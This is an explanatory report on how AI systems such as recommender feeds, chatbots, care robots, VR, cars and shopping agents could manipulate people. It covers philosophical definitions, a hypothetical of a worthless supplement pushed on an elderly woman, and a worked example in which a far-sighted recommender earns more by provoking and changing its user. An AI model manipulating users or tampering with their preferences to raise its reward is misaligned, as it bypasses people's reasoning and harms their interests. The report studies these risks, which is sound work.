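# How AI systems could manipulate people: recommender systems, chatbots, care robots, virtual reality, cars and agents

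## What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning. People have long accused advertisers, politicians and relatives of it, and they now accuse AI systems too: software that picks what they see, advises them, keeps them company, surrounds them with virtual scenes, drives their cars, acts for them and directs their work. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) dates the current wave of public concern to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their weak points. Before that, philosophers had mostly treated manipulation as a side issue in debates about what invalidates a patient's consent to treatment or whether advertising is fair. They still disagree about the definition, so the same feed or chatbot can count as manipulative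 under one definition and not under another.

Suppose a man wants a friend to lend him money. Every week he tells her that she has always been hopeless with figures, until she stops trusting her own judgement and lets him decide for her. This is gaslighting, and a stranger would call it manipulation, but not if the man had instead shown her his pay slips and a repayment plan and left her to check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, opens with ten manipulative tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and the threat to sulk.

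### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. The man with the pay slips is doing this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. The study uses "persuasion" alone to mean any influence directed at a belief or an action, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. A finding that a chatbot persuades people, in this sense, does not show how it does so.

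Coercion changes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, gives the example of a thief who says "your money or your life". The threat works because the victim understands it and draws the right conclusion.

Deception means intentionally causing a false belief, with or without a lie. Susser and colleagues count it as a special case of manipulation, and so does *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Manipulators can also use true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes.

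Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge influences choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing their price much. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", and a surgeon who knows this can pick the wording. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview. Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They say a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it gives information openly and helps people reflect. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on a bias and is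 meant to work without the customer's awareness, though they add that it may still be justified.

### Hidden influence and the open guilt trip

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so, even by trying to work out what was affecting them. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also explains why people feel played when they discover that someone had steered them.

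In a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that she will make her parents sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel very guilty. It does, and she cancels. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses the case against the hidden-influence account. Mike hides nothing, and Janice may understand exactly what he is doing, but he still seems to have manipulated her. Klenk adds a digital case in which Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and had not planned on children, but they still unsettle her.

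Susser and colleagues anticipate such cases and suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a covert one. They argue that people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide, so an open guilt-tripper has a manipulative habit but has not, strictly, manipulated anyone. This explanation fits a clumsy salesman better than Mike, who never tried to conceal anything and got what he wanted.

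Klenk's second objection does not depend on intuitions about Mike. If manipulation must be hidden, then an act no longer counts as manipulation when the target happens to spot the trick, even though the manipulator did exactly the same thing. Part of the blame then shifts to victims who failed to notice, and the natural remedy becomes teaching the public to be alert, when it should be restraining the people who play the tricks. Defenders of the definition could change it to *attempted* hidden influence, which would cover the target who spots the trick but would still exclude Mike's case.

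### Faulty mental states and mistakes

In the first version of his account (1996), Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who talks Othello into a murderous and baseless jealousy. On this account manipulation does not require secrecy, so an open guilt trip can qualify.

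Whether Mike is manipulating his daughter Janice depends on whose standard defines "faulty", and theorists in this camp disagree about that. In Barnhill's example, Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. If "faulty" means faulty by the manipulator's own standards, as Noggle held in 1996, Mike is not manipulating her, because he is trying to make her feel an emotion he considers fitting. If the standard is objective, he is manipulating her, provided the guilt is out of proportion. The objective reading is probably the only one that suits software, which has no view of its own about what anyone ought to feel, but applying it requires someone to judge how much guilt is warranted over a holiday.

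Pressure is harder for the account to explain. When a teenager nags for a phone until a parent gives in, the parent may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. *Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) widens the account to cover such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Adopting a faulty mental state is one kind of mistake. Another is acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia), as the parent does by buying the phone while still thinking it a bad idea.

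The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure always works by causing a mistake, and his doubts seem fair for emotional blackmail. Suppose a friend will stop speaking to you unless you do as he likes, and you care more about the friendship than about the matter at hand. Giving in may be the sensible choice. If so, you have made no mistake, and what your friend did is hard to explain with the Mistake Account.

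### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition looks at what the manipulator leaves out. M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

1. M aims, by some method, to get S to do, think or feel something; and
2. M disregards whether that method shows S whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Mike manipulates Janice if he would have used the guilt trip whether or not it showed her a good reason to stay at home. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this lack of concern "indifference". He replaces the earlier term, "carelessness", because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan very carefully.

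A difficult case for this view is a politician, imagined by the philosopher Moti Gorin, who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters. Many people will disagree, since the voters receive reasons that they can check and reject, as in rational persuasion. The definition also covers a lot of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this, replying that manipulation, so defined, is not always objectionable. The reply is consistent, but it makes calling something manipulation a much weaker complaint. Klenk concedes that a key challenge is to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

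Another odd result is that the same message can be manipulative or not, depending on why its designers chose it. A meditation app's reminder is manipulative if the company chose it because reminders increase use of the app, regardless of what they show the user, but not if the company chose it because it shows users a reason to meditate.

Under Sunstein's 2016 test, which Klenk discusses as a rival, an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this test, Mike is manipulative and the politician is not. The test is harder to apply to influence that nobody deliberates about or minds, such as dressing well for an interview, because the result depends on what "sufficiently" means. In the 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that any single definition will cover every case and offers two accounts. An approximate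 definition is enough for the legal right against manipulation that Sunstein proposes.

Cohen goes further and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely and no set of conditions identifies them all. This view is reasonable, since each exact definition handles a hard case poorly, but it gives regulators and engineers less guidance.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

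Susser and colleagues write intention into their definition, and several others at least suggest it. From there it is a short way to the conclusion that software cannot manipulate:

1. To manipulate someone is, among other things, to influence them with a certain intention.
2. An AI system has no intentions.
3. So an AI system cannot manipulate anyone.
4. A person counts as manipulated only if someone or something manipulates them.
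5. So a person whom only an AI system has influenced does not count as manipulated.

The argument does not excuse a firm that builds a system to manipulate people, because the firm has the intention and the software is its tool. It matters for a different case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which an algorithm tries out layouts, notifications and content and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm may settle on a tactic that would plainly be manipulation if a human had chosen it.

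Premise 1 is open to doubt, even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. The gifts are plausibly an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. Klenk's later work replaces intention with function. A recommender system, software that picks and ranks what each user is shown, may have the function of keeping people watching, and its choice of the next video does not depend on whether that video gives anyone a reason to watch.

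*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) argues against premise 4. It distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what the influencer does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what happens to the person influenced, and the second can exist without the first. If Iago were a machine, Othello's jealousy would still be manipulated. If Othello had come to the same belief through a bad dream, we would not say that he was manipulated. Klenk explains the difference by proposing that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. The words "in the relevant way" exclude remote causes. For example, a hostage kept in a cellar with only a piano may come to love playing it, but the kidnapping does not make that love manipulated.

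A machine can contribute to an injustice without intending anything. On this account, if people are entitled to the truth and a recommender system leads some of them to believe falsely that an election was rigged, they have been manipulated.

This avoids the question of machine minds, but it relies on a theory of what people are entitled to, which Klenk does not supply. In the human cases, the injustice is often just the manipulator's disregard for the victim's reasons. Without a manipulator, the injustice must lie in some other wrong, and "an entitlement to truth" is a large thing to assume. The account is also too broad. Klenk applies it to road underpasses built so low that some people could not reach a public beach, and concludes that the underpasses manipulated them. But the underpasses removed an option without affecting anyone's reasoning.

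The other reply denies premise 2 by defining intention through behaviour, with no claim about consciousness. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They review several ways of making this exact:

- Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the agent performed it, had an alternative, and could expect no better result from any other action, given its own model of the world and its own measure of value.
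- Hal Ashton's basic definition, which draws on criminal law, concerns results. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.
- Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test on this basis: alter how the system's actions affect a person and see whether it adapts so as to keep its influence.

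A recommender system meets Ashton's conditions for intending that users watch longer, because it could have shown another video, records watch time, predicts watch time before choosing, and scores higher when users watch longer. Showing that it also intends to bypass their reasoning would require evidence that it represents the user's state of mind and plans to change it. Such evidence is hard to get because many systems, including language models, have no model of the world that an investigator can read. Carroll and colleagues also stress that describing a system as having intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

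Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, reach a similar view of responsibility from the opposite premise. They hold that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone's autonomy. But they also hold that there are norms for how such systems ought to be, and that designers and users have the corresponding duties. Someone who accepts the whole five-step argument can therefore still object to the system and hold its designers and users responsible.

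### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems vary, but do not settle on a definition of their own. For each axis, the table gives a case of manipulation that lacks, or arguably lacks, the relevant feature, and a case that has the feature but is not manipulation. Some cases come from Carroll and colleagues and others from the debates above.

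| Axis | What it asks | Manipulation without it | It without manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Does changing the person raise the system's score in training? | An untrained system that hits on a manipulative output by chance | A system that has the incentive but never learns to act on it |
| Intent | Does the system plan how its behaviour will serve an objective? | Joan's gifts, if only a conscious plan counts | A tutoring program that orders exercises so as to change what pupils believe about mathematics |
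| Covertness | How far is the person unaware of how the system is trying to influence them? | Mike's guilt trip | A useful search ranking whose workings nobody outside the company knows |
| Harm | Is the person worse off than they would otherwise have been? | A trick that gets someone to take medicine they need | A robbery |

Carroll and colleagues would dispute one cell, because they think covertness is likely to be a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and one who knows and does not assent has been coerced. Janice's case does not fit either description well. She did not welcome the pressure, but the only option Mike removed was going without upsetting him. Even on Carroll and colleagues' view, covertness is not enough for manipulation, since most people have little idea how most of the software around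 them works.

Combining axes still leaves problems. One combined definition would count any covert and harmful behaviour that training rewards as manipulation, whether or not the system intends it. Carroll and colleagues think this is too lax, because it may include behaviour that a system produces only once, while trying actions at random. Adding intent makes the definition depend on something that nobody has an agreed way to measure. Harm is also hard to measure, because "worse off than otherwise" needs a baseline. For a news feed, the baseline might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and people's opinions would have drifted differently under each.

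Studying incentives is still useful, even though incentives don't define manipulation. Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from what training rewards, and designers can change those rewards without first agreeing on a definition.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, and on their definition every case of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm is the damage done by the resulting belief or act. Manipulation doesn't always cause outcome harm, because the attempt may fail or the resulting belief or act may not harm the person.

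In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the DeepMind team measured the process of manipulation by how often a language model used manipulative cues. They measured the outcome by how much people's beliefs and choices changed compared with those of a control group who read information cards. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict the size of the changes. The outcome measure is rough because it counts every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments.

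Most philosophers think that influence can still be manipulation when it benefits the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving stops her with a manipulative tactic. He has probably done the right thing, but it would have been better to stop her without the tactic. This suggests that the tactic was still a wrong, though her safety outweighed it. Massimo Renzo argues that Irving wrongs Tonya by putting his own aim, that she should reach her goal, in place of her freedom to decide whether and how to pursue it.

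Not everyone agrees that manipulation always involves a wrong that its benefits must outweigh. Barnhill builds the target's interests into the definition: the influence must make someone fall short in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their self-interest. That would exclude some benevolent cases. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so, and counts the small emotional manoeuvres that put a nervous guest at ease as manipulation. Noggle holds that it is always presumptively immoral and that only extreme situations justify it. They disagree partly about how broadly to define manipulation, and partly about whether getting round a person's reasoning wrongs them even when they end up better off. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely, so it does not cover most cases in which the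 person benefits.

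## The roles an AI system and a person can take

Definitions of manipulation apply to people as well as machines, but how a machine bypasses someone's reasoning depends on what it does for them. For example, a recommender feed can leave out an option, while a car can drive past one. Researchers have classified the relationships between people and machines several times since the 1990s, each time for a different purpose, and each scheme has gaps.

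### Earlier classifications

*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) sorted computers by how they change their users. A tool makes something easier to do. One example is a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's pulse leaves a set range. A medium supplies an experience. In a San Francisco museum exhibit, for example, visitors made imaginary choices about sex and saw how these affected their chances of contracting HIV. A social actor draws on the rules of social life, like the character on a children's CD-ROM who gave praise for eating fruit and vegetables. Fogg accepted that the three functions "mix and blur" in most products.

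The larger difficulty is that Fogg counts a computer as persuasive only if the people who design, distribute or adopt it intend to change someone. By this rule, a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them, and neither does an algorithm that has learned, without anyone planning it, that alarming headlines keep people scrolling. "Tool" has also become a very wide category, since it would now cover both the heart-rate monitor and a program that spends its owner's money.

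Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, don't need intent. They consider any learning program whose reward depends on what a user does, such as a recommender system that scores a point for each click. They model the user as someone who tries, imperfectly, to pick the best available action:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_j P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

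Here *A* is the set of options, *s*ᵢ the present situation and *s*ⱼ a possible outcome. *P* is how likely the user thinks that outcome is, and *U* is how much they value it. The program can interfere at different points:

- Coercion restricts *A*, as when a site makes people watch an advertisement before they can go on.
- Deception misleads the user about what an option will bring. Clickbait does this.
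- Trading offers something that benefits both sides, such as a good recommendation in return for a click.
- Nudging exploits the mental shortcuts that people use because they cannot work out the whole sum.
- Long use may change *P* or *U* themselves, so that the user comes to believe or want different things. Burr and colleagues call these second-order effects. They thought the evidence on addiction to social media was still insufficient.

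The scheme fits feeds well, but it assumes that the user makes the choice, can generally leave at any time and cannot converse with the program in ordinary language. A shopping agent makes the choice itself, someone in a car on a motorway cannot leave at any time, and a chatbot converses in ordinary language.

In research on cheating, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) described another set of four roles, in which machines might lead people to wrong others. A role model sets a bad example, an adviser recommends the wrongdoing, a partner joins in, and a delegate does it on the person's behalf. They found little sign that adults copy machines, although in one large experiment AI advice to cheat worked as well as human advice. They worried more about partners and delegates, because someone who only sets a goal need not look at how the machine reaches it. *Delegation to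 Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) later supported the concern about delegates. In all four roles, though, the user is the possible wrongdoer and someone else is the victim, so the roles do not cover a delegate that cheats its own user.

van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, looked at who starts the exchange. In intermittent interaction the person asks and the system answers. In continuous interaction the system watches a stream of input and comments when it has something to add, like software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The doctor can ignore the marks. In proactive interaction the system acts on its own reading of the situation, for example by turning on the lights, and the person may not know that it has done anything. This is the only one of the four schemes built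 around initiative, and it makes room for influence that nobody notices. But van Berkel and colleagues leave out systems that run in the background without engaging the user, such as spam filters, and a spam filter decides which messages a person sees. Timing also says little about what is at stake. Someone who opens a companion app every evening for a year starts each conversation, so each one counts as intermittent, just like asking for the weather.

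### Seven roles

The rest of this report uses seven roles, defined by what the AI does and what it leaves to the person. A selector picks what someone sees. An adviser answers questions or recommends a course of action. A companion offers a continuing relationship, through an app or a robot in the home. Surroundings are scenes that an AI generates or alters around a person, usually through a headset.

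An AI operator runs a machine while a person rides in it or supervises. *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI* calls these periods without direct human control "interaction-free usage" and predicts that they will become the normal way of using computers. An AI delegate acts for someone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants in this role, as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. An AI manager directs people's work.

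The table describes a typical product in each role.

| Role | What the AI controls | What the person still decides | Whether they notice an influence | How long it lasts | How easily they can leave | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Which items appear, and in what order | What to open and when to stop | They see the items but not what is missing | Seconds per item, often over years of use | Easy to close, harder to give up if friends are there | Publishers, sellers, other users |
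| Adviser | The content and wording of answers | Whether to ask, check and act | They see the advice but may miss a slant | One conversation, though a belief can outlast it | Easy, if they know where else to ask | Anyone their decision touches |
| Companion | Tone, attention, what it brings up again | What to confide and how often to return | They feel the warmth and may not ask what it is for | Months or years | Painful once they are attached | Family and friends |
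| Surroundings | What they see and hear | Where to look and what to do | Hard, with no unaltered scene to compare | One session at a time | Easy, by taking off the headset | Bystanders, people whose likeness appears |
| Operator | Steering, speed, often the route | The destination, and sometimes when to take over | They feel the movement but may not notice their own attention slipping | One journey | Only where it is safe to stop | Passengers and other road users |
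| Delegate | Which options it considers and which it acts on | The goal, the limits and any approval | Often they see only the result | One task, or a standing instruction | Easy to dismiss, but its acts may be hard to undo | Sellers, and anyone it contacts |
| Manager | Tasks, pace, ratings, sometimes pay | How to do the work, and whether to stay | They see the orders but seldom the rule behind them | As long as the job | Costs them their income | Co-workers and customers |

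Whether a person notices an influence is separate from whether they can leave. A warehouse worker may know exactly which program sets the pace but stay because they need the wages. Someone wearing a headset can take it off in a second but may see no reason to if they don't notice the influence.

### Overtrust

Most of the influence described so far comes through something the person sees or hears. Overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, allows influence without a message. If a navigation app has been right for a year and its user has stopped reading road signs, whoever controls the app can change where she goes without persuading her of anything.

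*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to rely on something, from reliance, the act of relying on it. People can rely too much on a system without trusting it too much, either by mistake or because they would rather not be responsible for the decision.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The paper uses this stricter standard because counting how often people agree with a system doesn't measure whether they can spot its errors. If a system is right nine times in ten, someone who accepts everything it says will also be right nine times in ten, but will have accepted every one of its errors.

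The best-known demonstration is a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues. Each participant first interacted with a guide robot during an ordinary task. Then the researchers set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists less worrying explanations. The participants may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the study. In further trials, people were put off only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Some then turned away, so simple obedience probably doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Others kept following, in some cases towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

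People also trust machines too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, though this depends heavily on context. Judges have ignored helpful AI recommendations on bail, while physicians reading medical images have changed correct diagnoses to match an AI system's suggestions. Chatbots may make over-reliance more likely because fluent answers are hard to fault. In research cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low, and several found the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

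Overtrust is not manipulation in itself, since people can overtrust an honest product whose makers would prefer them to be more cautious. But the makers can sell advertisers access to a trusted system, and the advertisers benefit because users check its output less.

### One useless supplement, six ways to sell it

Suppose a firm sells a sleep supplement that does nothing, and pays to have AI systems promote it to Pauline, who is 78 and sleeps badly. The sale reaches her in a different way each time, but the outcome harm is roughly the same because the pills are harmless apart from their price.

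At two in the morning, Pauline's feed shows her an advertisement. If it is labelled, she knows it is an advertisement, but not why it appeared at that moment. The reason may only be that people who are awake at that hour tend to click on such things. Burr and colleagues point out that a system learning from behaviour cannot distinguish between meeting someone's needs and finding their weaknesses. Pauline can scroll past or put the phone down, but she cannot see what the feed would have shown someone who sleeps well.

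The next day she asks a chatbot why she keeps waking at four. It suggests a regular bedtime, less tea and the supplement. The first two suggestions are sensible, which makes the supplement look sensible too. She knows exactly what the chatbot has recommended. She could ask for the evidence or talk to a pharmacist, but she has no particular reason to unless the chatbot mentions the payment.

Pauline's care robot says that it is worried about her and wishes she would try the pills. Pauline may know that robots don't worry, but saying no can still feel unkind, much as Janice found her father's guilt trip hard to resist even though she saw what he was doing. Pauline can refuse today, but the robot will be in the kitchen again tomorrow. If her daughter arranged for it, Pauline may not feel free to send it back.

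In a virtual garden, Pauline sees an avatar that looks a little like her daughter take one of the supplement pills and settle down to sleep. She has heard no claim about the supplement that she could check. She can take the headset off at any time, but if she doesn't notice the resemblance, she won't know there is anything to refuse. Her daughter also has a grievance, because the firm used her likeness.

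Pauline's self-driving car suggests stopping at a pharmacy that has paid for customers. She knows about the stop and can say no, but she probably doesn't know about the payment or whether another pharmacy is closer. After the car has driven her safely for a year, she may also have learned to go along with its suggestions, although safe driving is no evidence that it chooses shops well.

Finally, her shopping agent adds the supplement to the weekly basket. If it asks for approval, she can remove the supplement if she notices it among the thirty items. If it has standing permission to buy, she finds out when the box arrives and can only send it back. This case is awkward for most definitions of manipulation, because she never reasoned about the pills and so the agent did not interfere with her reasoning. Perhaps it exploits her habit of skimming the list. Or perhaps it has betrayed her without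 manipulating her, as a dishonest housekeeper could.

Pauline has no employer, so a manager could influence her only through someone else. If the software at a care agency rated home helpers by how many boxes of the supplement they sold, her helper would have a reason to recommend it. Pauline would see only the helper, whom she likes.

If every system told her about the payment, she could discount the chatbot's advice and turn down the car's detour. The same notice would help her much less with the robot, which appeals to her sympathy. With the agent, the notice would help only if it came before the purchase.

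### Products with two roles at once

ChatGPT is an adviser that also carries advertising. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns there since OpenAI launched advertisements in early 2026, according to the company's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the sponsored item.

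The adviser therefore contains a selector, which can draw on what people tell the adviser. Burr and colleagues described an earlier auction of this kind, Google's, which weighed each advertiser's bid against the estimated chance of a click. But a search query may be only a few words long, while Pauline, asking a chatbot about her nights, might mention her age, her late husband and everything she has already tried.

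The layout partly determines whether a user can tell the AI system's role as adviser from its role as selector of advertisements. When a labelled advertisement appears below an answer, she can read the advice on its own. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also tested advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is processing an answer, so users see them while waiting for advice. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The user still asks questions and reads answers, but the adviser now represents a seller. Clicking the advertisement marks this change, but people may not have it in mind ten messages later.

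A voice assistant in a car combines several roles. Mhatre (2026), in *4 Android Auto Gemini Voice Commands That Can Upgrade Your Daily Drive*, describes how Google's assistant Gemini finds stops, builds playlists, manages shopping lists and summarises emails. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* that in October Google brought its Personal Intelligence feature to Android Auto and to cars with Google software built in. Gemini is an adviser when it suggests a stop, a selector when it builds a playlist and a delegate when it changes the shopping list. In an ordinary car the driver, not Gemini, is the operator, and so has little attention left for checking what the assistant proposes.

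Classifying each act instead of each product resolves most of these cases. A car is an adviser when it suggests going to the pharmacy, an operator when it turns towards the pharmacy without being asked, and a delegate when it orders the pills, even if the same software does all three within a minute.

The line between adviser and companion is harder to draw this way. Gabriel and colleagues expect the same assistants to serve as research helpers, counsellors and companions, and no single message marks the change from adviser to companion. Two better signs of companionship are that the person returns without a question to ask and that giving up the system would hurt. By those signs, the same chatbot can be an adviser to one user and a companion to another.

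## Recommender systems that choose what people see

On Twitter, now called X, around 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred of them, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system picks those few hundred, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each post. People sometimes respond to posts they wouldn't ask to see.

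### How software ranks a feed

The software first removes clearly illegal posts, such as child sexual abuse material. It then narrows the millions of remaining posts to a set of candidates, scores each one for the particular user, sorts them by score and inserts advertisements.

Scoring needs a target that software can measure. Platforms live on advertising, so they want people to enjoy the service and stay, but "keep people entertained" doesn't settle whether a cat video should go above a news report. Engagement stands in for that goal because a model can predict it post by post. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They included reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for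 at least two minutes. In simplified form, a ranker of this kind adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{the user does } k \mid \text{the user sees post } i)$$

Here *k* runs over the kinds of engagement, and *w*ₖ is the weight the platform gives each. According to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Twitter's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 1% chance of a reply, even an angry one, and no chance of a like outranks a post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply.

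The predictions come from past behaviour. Each time the system shows someone a post, it records the post, the data it had about the user and what the user did next. If the model predicted a 5% chance of a click and the user clicked, training adjusts the model so that similar posts score a little higher for similar users. People therefore produce training data just by using the service, without being asked why they clicked.

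The reason someone clicked on an article can affect what they want to see next, but a record of clicks doesn't include it. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, so it offers both an article on federal politics, which only Alice is likely to want.

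### What people do and what they say they want

Economists call a preference "revealed" if they infer it from someone's choices and "stated" if they ask. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people's answers can be dishonest or swayed by the wording of the question, and that choices reveal preferences only if people choose fairly rationally. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which their choices may not show. For example, a man may click on celebrity gossip every night but wish he didn't care about it, and his clicks won't show that wish.

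Platforms collect some stated preferences through short surveys and "show less" buttons. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

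Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the service, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts people wanted.

Ranking posts by what people say they want has its own drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. Nearly all of the drop in hostility occurred because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. There were few tweets to choose from, and half came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

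Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap between feeds and values. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the gap. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to argue, and a ranker that weights replies heavily would then show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the data on individual behaviour included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

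### Why a system might gain by changing its user

Better data could reduce measurement errors such as mistaking an angry reply for interest, but it would not help if the system can raise its score by changing the person.

Suppose a feed can show calm posts or provocative ones. Calm posts earn 1 point of engagement per step. Provocative posts earn 0.5 at first because the user finds them unpleasant. But seeing one changes her, and from then on they earn 1.5.

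| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Provocative posts | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows calm posts, because they score 1 point and provocative posts score 0.5. Over two steps, the strategies tie at 2 points each. Over three steps, provocative posts win, 3.5 to 3. A system that looks three steps ahead therefore has an incentive to influence the user, because changing the user raises its score.

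Designers often make later rewards count for less, multiplying each further step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Provocative posts then win over three steps if

$$0.5 + 1.5\gamma + 1.5\gamma^2 > 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2,$$

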